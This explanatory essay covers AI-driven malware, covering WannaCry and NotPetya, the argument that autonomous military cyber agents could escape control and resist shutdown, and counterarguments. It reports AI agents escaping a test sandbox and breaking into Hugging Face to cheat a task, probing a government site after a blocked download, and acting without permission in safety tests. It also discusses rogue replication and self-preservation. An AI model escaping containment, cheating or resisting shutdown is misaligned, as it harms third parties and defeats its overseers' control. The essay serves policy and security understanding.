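# AI-driven malware that adapts and resists shutdown, and the threat to state infrastructure

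## How ordinary malware works and how it is stopped

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of computers without permission. Criminals use it to steal and extort money, and governments use it to spy on or sabotage one another. Most malware is conventional, meaning that its developers decide how it will attack before they release it, and it then does much the same thing on every machine it reaches. AI-driven malware uses an AI model while it runs to decide what to do next. Researchers disagree about how much difference this makes. The question matters most for state infrastructure, the systems a state depends on, including power, water, transport, health care and government networks.

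Malware often enters a computer through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something not permitted, but it can also get in with a stolen password. When the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. A flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has issued a patch is called a zero-day. Once inside, some malware receives instructions from a command server, a computer that attackers use to control infected machines. A worm depends less on such instructions because it copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step.

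Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, are the usual yardsticks for what malware can do to a society. Both were conventional.

### WannaCry

WannaCry locked the files on a computer and demanded payment to release them. On 12 May 2017 it struck more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, traces its effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, although it did not specifically target the NHS.

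WannaCry locked computers at only 34 of those trusts. The other 46 reported no infection but still lost services, in some cases because staff shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and in others because the trust shared records with an infected trust that had gone offline. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at 19,494, based on the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and the NHS never calculated the cost.

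The damage WannaCry did to the NHS was avoidable. Microsoft released *MS17-010* (2017), the patch for the vulnerability that WannaCry exploited, on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, the NHS's technology arm, sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the patch. About 5% of NHS equipment ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, and some of that equipment was inside MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. According to the National Audit Office, all 88 trusts whose security NHS Digital inspected before the attack had failed, but NHS Digital had no power to make them act.

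Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, stopped the worm that same evening, more or less by accident, as he recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He ran a copy of WannaCry on a test machine and saw it try to contact an internet address that nobody owned. He registered the address, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year, expecting to use it to count infected machines. An employee then told him that the registration had triggered the locking of files, and for a few minutes he believed it. He ran the worm twice more and found that it quit when it could reach the address and locked the machine when it could not. Every new copy worldwide made the same check, so once the address was registered, those copies quit too.

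Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. Some thought it was an emergency off-switch, while Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to detect researchers' test machines. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither explanation satisfactory, because researchers routinely register such addresses and one of them was bound to find this one.

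Hutchins warned at once that he had stopped only one version, and that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Three days after the outbreak, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that looked for a different address but was otherwise much the same. Check Point registered that address, and the new version stopped too. This is fairly typical of how conventional malware recovers from a setback. WannaCry could not switch to a new address on its own, so somebody had to edit the program and send it out again.

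### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, traces it to a Ukrainian tax accounting program and dates the attackers' break-in at the program's maker to 14 April or earlier. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but CISA thought it unlikely that anyone could restore the files, even with the attackers' help, and judged that the malware behaved more like a destructive weapon than a tool for extortion. The White House blamed the Russian military in February 2018 and put the damage at "billions of dollars".

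Four-fifths of that damage was in Ukraine, according to an estimate by the security firm ESET cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Elsewhere, the shipping company Maersk had ports closed around the world, and Fortune (2018) reported that it expected to spend up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. According to the charges, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* and not tested in court, three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its most important computer systems for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard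 and colleagues, 2026) repeats a widely cited total of $10 billion, but that figure comes from a journalist's 2018 account and is safer to treat as an estimate than as a measured loss.

NotPetya exploited the same vulnerability as WannaCry, along with a related one. The March patch, which was 15 weeks old by then, closed both, but it would not have been enough to stop NotPetya. CISA found that in most cases NotPetya spread best by stealing the logins of people who used an infected machine and then using them to open others. A patch does not block a valid password, so an organisation that had updated nearly all its computers could still lose many of them through the one it had missed. Guan and colleagues write that patching a finite set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of worms, which is true of WannaCry but too strong a claim for NotPetya.

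Still, NotPetya was conventional malware. Its developers gave it a few ways to spread and a fixed list of file types to encrypt, and it could not add to either.

### Four ordinary countermeasures

Defenders have four main ways of dealing with malware, and each of them rests on an assumption about the attacker.

Patching works only if the software's maker already knows about the flaw and the repair reaches the machine before the attack does. It cannot stop attacks that use zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about. Even when a repair exists, it often arrives too late for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's skill. In the NHS, these included old equipment, suppliers who were slow to help and a lack of checks. Organisations can patch faster when they are frightened. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after WannaCry struck, 44% of England's GP practices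 had applied the necessary patches, which a warning in March had not prompted them to do. An easier defence is to block connections that a machine has no need to accept. According to the National Audit Office, trusts that had managed their internet-facing firewalls properly would have escaped infection whether or not they had patched.

Antivirus products recognise known code. Analysts study a captured sample and write a description of it, which the product uses to find matches. Detection can spread quickly among products. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017), first issued on the day of the NotPetya attack, reported in an update that 52 of 61 antivirus products now detected the worm. But someone has to be attacked before there is a sample to study, and the method works only if the next copy resembles the last one closely enough to match. Products that watch for suspicious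 behaviour depend less on this resemblance, but they still need a description of roughly what an attack looks like.

The third approach is to take away whatever the malware depends on outside the infected machine. Police and security companies have broken up large networks of hijacked computers by seizing command servers, and researchers like Hutchins do something similar on a smaller scale by registering the addresses that malware contacts. The infected machines then contact the defenders instead, who can count them, warn their owners and sometimes take control of the malware. This works only if the malware needs to contact something that defenders can find and lawfully take over. Attackers have long known of this weakness, and Grooten notes that some malware changes the addresses it contacts every day, by a rule the attackers set in advance, so that they can regain control even after losing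 all their servers. While the address he had registered was holding WannaCry back, Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm had such a rule, and it did not.

The remaining option is to disconnect infected machines, wipe them and restore their contents from a clean backup. This is the most dependable remedy and by far the most expensive, as Maersk's bill suggests. It works only if defenders find every infected machine, since one left running may reinfect the others. The backups must also be intact, so CISA recommends testing them regularly. CISA advises segmentation too, which means dividing a network into parts so that a break-in in one cannot easily reach the others. Segmentation matters a good deal for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches, because an operator may be unable to switch these computers off for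 cleaning without cutting the service they provide. Disconnecting systems can itself cause harm, as it did at the 46 uninfected NHS trusts, so an attacker can do some damage just by frightening an organisation into disconnecting itself.

### The properties claimed for AI-driven malware

The AI model in AI-driven malware is normally a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when it is connected to tools that let it act, see the result and act again. Companies sell agents for office work and programming. These agents detect when something has failed and try another way, which makes them useful but also worries security researchers.

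Where the model runs makes a large difference to the defender. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can monitor how people use it and cut them off. Malware that relies on a hosted model therefore has a weak point similar to a command server, controlled by a company with strong reasons to help. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. No provider can withdraw it, and malware could in principle run it on the victims' own hardware. Guan and colleagues tested an experimental worm that did this on an isolated network. They argue that such a worm has no single point of control whose removal would stop it from spreading.

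Writers who regard AI-driven malware as a new kind of threat attribute four properties to it. Learning means gathering information about a target and using it in later decisions. Adaptation means changing the method of attack when an attempt fails or a machine differs from what the malware's developers expected. Self-repair means recovering from its own errors, weaknesses in its own code or the loss of some copies. Shutdown resistance is the ability of malware or an AI agent to keep running despite attempts to stop it, either because of its structure (many independent copies, for instance) or because of its own actions. The table compares these claimed properties with conventional malware.

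| Claimed property | What conventional malware does | Countermeasure the property would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Collects only what its authors told it to collect, such as passwords | Patching, because closing one flaw would leave the malware free to find another weakness in the same network |
| Adaptation | Repeats a fixed set of methods on every machine | Recognising known code, because each attack could look different |
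| Self-repair | Depends on its authors to release a corrected version | Isolating and cleaning machines, because surviving copies could replace lost ones or correct the fault that exposed them |
| Shutdown resistance | Sometimes changes the addresses it contacts, by a rule fixed in advance | Seizing command servers, because there might be no server to seize and no provider to cut the malware off |

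The entries in the right-hand column of the table are claims, and some are better supported than others. The two kinds of malware also overlap. NotPetya stole logins on one machine and used them on the next, which is a crude way of exploiting what it found. Malware was using changing lists of addresses to survive the loss of its servers well before language models existed, and a worm that has spread to thousands of machines is hard to remove whether or not any copy of it can reason. Supporting one of these claims therefore requires evidence that AI-driven malware can do what the entry describes, and that it does so well enough to defeat a countermeasure that would have stopped a conventional attack on the same network.

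## The case that autonomous cyber weapons could cause a catastrophe

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that a government could build AI-driven malware as a weapon, lose control of it and never manage to get rid of it. The paper is about AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations with no human help. It calls the danger a catastrophic risk, which the American judge Richard Posner defines as an event of "low or unknown probability" that would cause enormous losses if it happened, often including losses that money cannot measure. Posner put the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 near the bottom of the scale, with pandemics and large asteroid strikes above it. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks were well below the level of the tsunami. Under Posner's definition, there must be a credible way for the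 event to happen, but it does not have to be likely.

Dubber and Lazar thought two groups of researchers were overlooking this route. People who worried about losing control of AI mostly had a future superintelligence in mind and were vague about how it would do damage, while military ethicists concentrated on robots that kill. The paper's main new claim is that AI roughly like today's would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

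In June 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this sort. They argued that AI tools could already handle each stage of a cyberattack, alone or nearly so, except the last, when the attacker is inside a network and has to decide what to do there. They thought the remaining work was mostly joining the parts together. That probably understates how much work remained. Several of their examples are of state hackers asking a chatbot for help, which shows that a chatbot is useful to hackers but not that it could replace them.

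### Why governments would build them

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons for a government to build such a weapon and aim it at electricity, fuel and water. One is coercion, since a state that can cut off another country's power can make demands of it. The other is automatic retaliation. In nuclear strategy, a "dead hand" is a system that strikes back even if the enemy has killed the people who would have given the order. A cyber version might appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race in which states deploy these weapons before testing them properly, though they give no example of a state doing so.

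Cyber coercion has had little success so far. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists six reasons. A state that reveals a cyber weapon to threaten an enemy gives that enemy a chance to patch the flaw the weapon relies on. Small changes to the target's software can shut out attackers who got in long before. Enemies can copy a weapon once someone has used it. Attackers who want more speed usually have to give up some force or control, and most of the damage is reversible. The sixth reason, that cyberattacks alone rarely make a government change course, follows largely from the other five. When Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems at the start of the 2022 invasion, the effects were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly.

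The first reason is a particular problem for a dead hand, which deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Bahrami and colleagues think AI will ease this problem, because a system that keeps finding new ways into a network loses little when the enemy learns of one of them, and it can continuously monitor the target for changes that would lock it out. If they are right, a state could announce that it has a dead hand without revealing how it works.

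Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They describe two attacks on Iran's petrol stations, both of which they attribute to Israel. The first disabled about 80% of the stations in October 2021, and the second disabled about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to protect them. This suggests that a state can hit the same infrastructure twice. They credit AI with maintaining access on this scale, mainly because they think people could not have monitored so many targets. They know of no complete AI-enabled strategic campaign in public sources. Two of the five authors work at Dreadnode, where one of them builds AI agents for hacking.

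Still, Dubber and Lazar's argument does not strictly depend on coercion working. Governments have built many weapons that performed worse than they hoped, and such a weapon could still escape their control. The American government is interested in using AI agents for offence. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt them for both "network defense and disruption". According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, reports emerged in June that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations. Neither the strategy nor the NSA's reported use of Mythos amounts to an autonomous weapon aimed at power stations.

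### Why a lost weapon might be hard to stop

A military robot that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, and Dubber and Lazar compare such a loss of control to an industrial accident. Software needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance crew, so nobody can stop it by cutting off its supplies.

AI-driven malware still needs either a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw, or machines with powerful graphics chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that few servers on the open internet have suitable chips, although the number is growing and capable models are getting smaller. For now, defenders may be able to cut off the malware's access to the model or chips it needs.

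The argument about dispersal is stronger. Dubber and Lazar accept that one model in one data centre is as fragile as one robot. But once the model has copies around the world, defenders have to find every copy and cannot stop it by seizing a machine or cutting a connection. They add that a weapon could divide its model among many machines and keep duplicates of each part, so that the machines still running could make up for the ones defenders had cleaned. In the terms used earlier, such a weapon would have both self-repair and shutdown resistance.

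They admit that slow and unreliable connections would make a model divided in this way sluggish and easier to notice, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect well-funded states to solve it within a few years. The research they cite is about running models across many machines, which is easier than doing so on stolen machines whose owners are trying to stop you. They also overlook a drawback of dividing the model. It works only if every part is available somewhere, so the weapon needs duplicate parts, and each duplicate is one more thing for defenders to find.

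They conclude from this that a single lost weapon could become a lasting problem for the whole world. It might escape during development, or a government might release it and be unable to call it back. They imagine it scattered across the internet and active only occasionally, and suggest that removing it completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

But malware that is hard to remove can't necessarily do enormous damage. It can survive for years on neglected computers without threatening a power station. To meet Posner's definition, a lost weapon would have to survive and also remain able to break into well-guarded systems as their owners changed them. The case that it could survive is much stronger than the case that it could keep breaking in.

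Dubber and Lazar also say little about how operators would lose control, beyond blaming haste. According to Just Security's article on autonomous operations, a design flaw might lead the weapon away from its purpose, an enemy might take it over, or several agents might interact in a way nobody foresaw. An agent built to defeat an enemy's defences is also likely to be good at defeating its own operators' attempts to switch it off.

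In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment meant to isolate them. According to Just Security's commentary on government cyber operations, the models got out, exploited many zero-days and broke into other companies' systems while trying to complete the test task. The models were not weapons, and the commentary treats the episode as a warning that did little harm. But it resembled the start of an escape, and it happened despite OpenAI's precautions against one.

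### Deliberate release and spreading unprompted

Nobody told those models to leave the test environment, so they differ from a worm that someone releases on purpose. Air and colleagues make a similar distinction between two threat models, one in which people deliberately release an AI agent that copies itself and another in which an agent starts copying itself without being told to.

Deliberate release needs only capable software and someone willing to use it. States and criminals already have motives, such as evading sanctions, gathering intelligence or keeping access to a network while its owners try to remove them. The refusals that developers train into open-weight models offer little protection, because users can remove them with further training. The hardware is also cheap to rent. Air and colleagues put the price at $1 to $2 an hour for a chip that can run the smaller models they tested.

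An agent that spreads unprompted faces more obstacles. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in 2024 called this danger "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The agent first has to try to replicate without instructions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Air and colleagues cite, had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, although the models' ability to replicate had risen sharply. One of the most capable models would also have to get its own files out of its developer's computers, or recreate them, and then find specialised hardware to run on. Air and colleagues expect these barriers to fall as smaller models improve. They also cite theoretical work predicting that training agents for longer tasks will encourage self-preservation, since an agent that is switched off cannot finish its task.

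AI companies now give less weight to replication in their safety rules. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards.

The lost weapon that Dubber and Lazar describe falls somewhere between the two threat models. People build it and give it the ability to spread, and it keeps running after they want it to stop. Their scenario is easier to believe than one in which an AI system develops ambitions of its own, because a badly worded order might be enough to cause it. Dubber and Lazar do not discuss whether a government could prevent this by building in an off-switch. A military might prefer not to include one, because an enemy who discovered it could use it too.

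### Fragility and size

Dubber and Lazar discuss one objection, that AI agents are too fragile to work without supervision because they mishandle unusual situations and an enemy can feed them false information. They reply that software can make sense of a computer network more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and comes with labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage even though neither could adapt.

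This is the weakest of their replies. An agent can read network traffic without knowing which of a company's servers matter or how a pumping station works. Earlier in the same paper, they warn that success in hacking contests does not reflect the "messiness and complexity of cyberspace", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that cyberspace is easy to read. NotPetya is also a weak precedent because it was simple, and simple programs tend to be reliable. An agent that makes a new decision at every step has many more chances to go wrong.

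Later results have weakened the objection that AI-driven malware is fragile. According to Just Security's article on autonomous operations, the leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking tests until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues spread to an average of 62% of the machines on its test network. Neither result shows how an agent would cope with defenders who were trying to mislead it.

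The second objection is that AI models are so large that a weapon would be detected when it copied itself. Dubber and Lazar point to several breaches, including those at the insurer Anthem and the phone company AT&T, in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. The largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy takes up about 119 gigabytes, so a weapon could probably move its model around some networks undetected. Staying hidden is harder, because a running model makes heavy use of expensive chips, and their owners have reason to notice.

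Dubber and Lazar also say that a weapon could avoid attention by installing itself in full on only a few machines. No doubt it could, but having few full copies would also make it easier to wipe out. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that dispersal is dangerous because there would be too many copies to find.

### Whether a ban could work

Dubber and Lazar doubt the remaining objection, that governments could simply ban these weapons. Their best reason is that a ban would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles without disabling them, but to check a cyber weapon, the inspector would have to learn which vulnerabilities it exploits. Once those are known, somebody can patch them, so a government that let inspectors in would be giving up the weapon.

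AI adds another difficulty because a forbidden weapon may look like an ordinary product. The hackers behind a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and attributed to the Chinese state, used Anthropic's commercial programming agent together with their own software, as Just Security's article notes. An inspector would therefore learn very little from finding a programming agent on a military computer.

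Code also spreads more easily than enriched uranium. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools developed by the NSA, and WannaCry and NotPetya later used one of them. Dubber and Lazar infer that a ban would not stop secret work or affect criminals and rogue states, the actors most willing to take risks. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent.

These last points are less persuasive. A ban that restrained only the major military powers would still restrain those best able to build the weapon, and the paper gives no evidence for its warning about complacency. The paper also notes that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, so governments evidently see value in some limits that nobody can verify.

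Just Security's article agrees that a blanket ban is unlikely to succeed and recommends narrower commitments. States would promise not to use autonomous agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons, and affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilians apply to such agents. The United States would require senior approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations. The promises would be no easier to verify than a ban, but a government can adopt an approval rule without waiting for other countries.

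Dubber and Lazar prefer to slow the spread of the weapons. They want governments to avoid operations that might leak the tools and never to give the tools to proxies, the outside groups that states use to deny involvement. American policy has since moved towards using outsiders more. A presidential memorandum of summer 2026, described in Just Security's commentary, set up a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control, and does not rule out AI agents. These supervised companies are not the deniable proxies that Dubber and Lazar had in mind, but each one that takes part is another place from which a tool could leak.

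They also ask researchers to weigh the risks before publishing models or code that could help to build such a weapon. Guan and colleagues left technical details out of their paper and planned to give only vetted researchers access to the worm itself. Such restraint can protect specialised parts of a weapon, but nobody can recall the open-weight models that anyone can already download. The other proposals, such as better detection and manual fallback for utilities, would be useful even if nobody ever built such a weapon.

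### Cheaper attacks on more targets

Guan and colleagues make the more modest claim that attackers would no longer have to choose between tailored attacks and worms, because AI-driven malware would tailor its attack to each machine as it spread. This claim does not depend on what governments want or on anyone losing control. Traditionally, paying experts to tailor an attack to one target has worked well but been slow and expensive, so attackers have saved it for valuable targets. A worm costs almost nothing per victim but works only on machines with the flaws it was built to exploit.

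An attack is worth making if the chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth to the attacker, is greater than the cost of trying. Suppose a tailored attack costs $50,000 in skilled labour and works half the time. The attacker then gains only from targets worth more than $100,000, which rules out most small clinics and town water companies. If the cost falls to $100 and the odds stay the same, anything worth more than $200 becomes a target.

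Guan and colleagues go further and put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero, because the worm runs on its victims' computers. This estimate leaves out the cost of developing the worm and the risk that each infection will alert a defender or help the police. Ordinary worms also spread at almost no cost. The AI-driven worm differs from them mainly in *p*, which for an ordinary worm is zero on any machine without a flaw it was built to exploit.

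Defenders can use the same technology to find and fix flaws cheaply. Bahrami and colleagues accept this but expect attackers to benefit first. An attacker needs only one way in and can use a new tool immediately, while defenders have to meet purchasing and compliance rules before using it.

The war in Ukraine offers some support for the economic argument. Just Security's article cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyberattacks became cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the attackers used up what they had prepared. If a shortage of skilled people held Russia back, AI agents would ease it. Regional utilities and health care providers, many of which already struggle to keep up with basic security, would be most at risk.

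## The case that AI speeds up familiar attacks without changing their nature

Many security researchers accept that AI will make attacks cheaper and more common, but think predictions of catastrophe are wrong. They see AI-driven malware as another step in a long history of automation. In their view, it does what attackers already did, only faster, and the usual defences still work where organisations use them.

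John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, holds a version of this view, even though Google announced in November 2026 that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". He said attackers mostly still go after known flaws that nobody has fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale" (quoted in Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). He also warned that security teams would need more automated defences to keep up.

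### Old flaws and old methods

Official assessments largely support Hultquist on methods. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, predicted that AI would mostly improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. Eighteen months later, the attacks the NCSC was seeing involved no new weaknesses, and good practice would have prevented nearly all of them, according to Alexander Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

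The NCSC also predicted in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because such attacks would still need skilled people. That forecast has proved less accurate, although whether it was wrong depends on what counts as "advanced".

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint warning, published as the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can log in and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted none of this was new. Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on security, points out in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that a US Senate committee heard much the same advice in 1998. But the agencies also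 expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence within months. CyberScoop noted that they cited no secret sources for that forecast.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, makes the fullest case that AI has not changed the nature of attacks in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). In 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Emotet, which police dismantled in 2021 after it infected 1.6 million systems, spread by replying to messages in its victims' inboxes. None used a language model, and using one would have slowed them down. Hutchins reckons that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to respond to "hello".

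These worms were fast because they were simple, so they are weak evidence about attacks that need decisions. Hutchins accepts that in the most damaging criminal attacks, people still do most of the work once they are inside a network. He thinks criminals could have automated this work with ordinary software but have not bothered because they already succeed often enough.

Hutchins also points to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike on how long attackers take to move beyond the first machine they enter. The average was 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case took 27 seconds, but the average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with Hutchins about defence but accuses him of picking his evidence, because he accepts these times but dismisses an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI,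 reported in the same press release. His choice is partly defensible, since CrowdStrike can time an intrusion but often has to infer whether the intruder used AI. Still, AI could be sustaining a trend that began without it, and the times alone cannot show whether it is.

### How well the tools work

Hutchins doubts that AI-driven malware will be as cheap and reliable as the economic argument for worrying about it assumes. He cites a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then widely regarded as the best model for hacking, ten attempts at taking over a simulated company network. The model succeeded three times, against a deliberately vulnerable network with no security products and nobody defending it. Hutchins puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and thinks a criminal could hire several people for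 that.

This is good evidence that the model was unreliable, but poor evidence about what attackers can do now. The average attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, and the success rate was still rising when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the institute was testing a newer model, Mythos 5, by August. Attackers also don't have to pay for the best model. According to the NCSC, they now combine freely available attack tools with cheap open-weight models, which they can run against many targets at once at little cost.

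Laboratory results may overstate AI's capabilities in other ways. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a network that researchers had built, but a real network has staff who may notice unusual activity and unplug a cable. Page (2026) reported in *You can't patch your way out of it* that not all experts saw the worm as a reason to panic.

Real attacks have shown similar weaknesses. Google found that AI attack tools often leave recognisable traces and that some of the attack code they write does not work. The NCSC also finds that defenders can easily see the tools at work, though it warns that later versions may be harder to detect.

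An attacker's noise helps defenders only if someone notices it and responds in time. Hutchins himself thinks the most common failure is that organisations react too slowly after their security software raises the alarm. A small water company with no security staff would gain very little from facing a noisy attacker.

Hutchins's claims about attackers' methods have held up better than his claim about how many attackers use AI. He reasonably complains that the industry spent weeks discussing "the first AI-powered ransomware", which was a New York university's research project that nobody had used in an attack. In September 2026 he concluded that most attackers were not adopting AI, but by late November Alexander Martin was reporting that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors.

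### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Some of the alarm about AI-driven malware comes from incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. In the best-known case, an agent escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to its test. Newspapers wrote that the agent had gone "rogue".

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent had in effect cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He did not claim the agent had developed malicious goals, but he objected to the idea that it had simply followed instructions,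 since breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

Woodward and Hobbhahn agree about most of what happened but disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the people in charge. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to measure its full ability. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the company had not isolated or monitored the agent very well. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher formerly at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have disconnected the test from the outside world altogether.

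Schneier dislikes the word "rogue" because it excuses those people. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he prefers to compare AI agents to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. He disputes reports that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health agency. OpenAI's agents had been looking for a statistic on medicine costs. When the agency's website blocked the download, they probed it for vulnerabilities without success, then fetched the file from another of the agency's servers. The file was public, and Schneier objects to calling every such episode a cyberattack.

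He is right that the headlines exaggerated the damage, but he is a little too generous to the agents. After an ordinary refusal, they looked for a way to break in, and they might have found one on a less well-protected site. The AI Security Institute also recorded agents acting without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single test, according to Schneier's August report. Better management can reduce the harm from such behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour keeps happening.

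Schneier explains in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026) that nobody can list every exception when giving an instruction. One researcher trained a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. People usually fill such gaps with common sense. Schneier expects AI to find loopholes in tax law, finance and politics as well as in software, and calls this "a difference in kind, not just degree". He therefore only partly supports the view that AI speeds up familiar attacks without changing their nature, although in September he was still much more worried about human hackers using AI than about AI acting by itself.

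Other researchers are sceptical that a runaway AI could spread across the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning", as Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many machines, stay there or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models running in the wild, because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers.

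Tait's objection is strong when applied to an escape by the very largest models. It does not cover a worm that someone builds around a smaller open-weight model, like those Air and colleagues had agents copy from machine to machine.

### When more speed makes a different problem

Schneier and Hultquist both take speed and scale seriously, and in some areas, most clearly patching, enough of either changes what defenders have to do. Suppose an organisation takes *P* days to install a patch, and attackers begin exploiting the flaw *E* days after the patch is released. The organisation is exposed for *P* − *E* days if *P* is greater than *E*, and is not exposed otherwise.

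WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, so a hospital that took 30 days to install it was safe. It would still have been safe if the attackers had needed only 40 days, but if they had needed three, it would have been exposed for 27 days. The extra speed matters most when attacks begin to arrive before the defender has patched, which happens sooner for organisations that patch slowly. The NCSC found in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to shrink it further. Even immediate patching cannot prevent a zero-day attack, because the flaw is exploited before a patch exists.

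By the same reasoning, extra speed can do only limited further damage. An organisation that needs two days to contain an intruder is already too slow to stop one who needs 29 minutes, so it would be little worse off against one who needs 29 seconds.

The volume of patches can cause a similar break, and AI is adding to it by helping software makers find flaws. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, noted that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Record reported that his colleague Ollie Whitehouse had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". A team that can test and install 100 patches a month but receives 150 will be 600 behind after a year, and working slightly harder won't be enough to keep up.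 The number of flaws exaggerates the work, though, because one update can fix hundreds. When Horne spoke in early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

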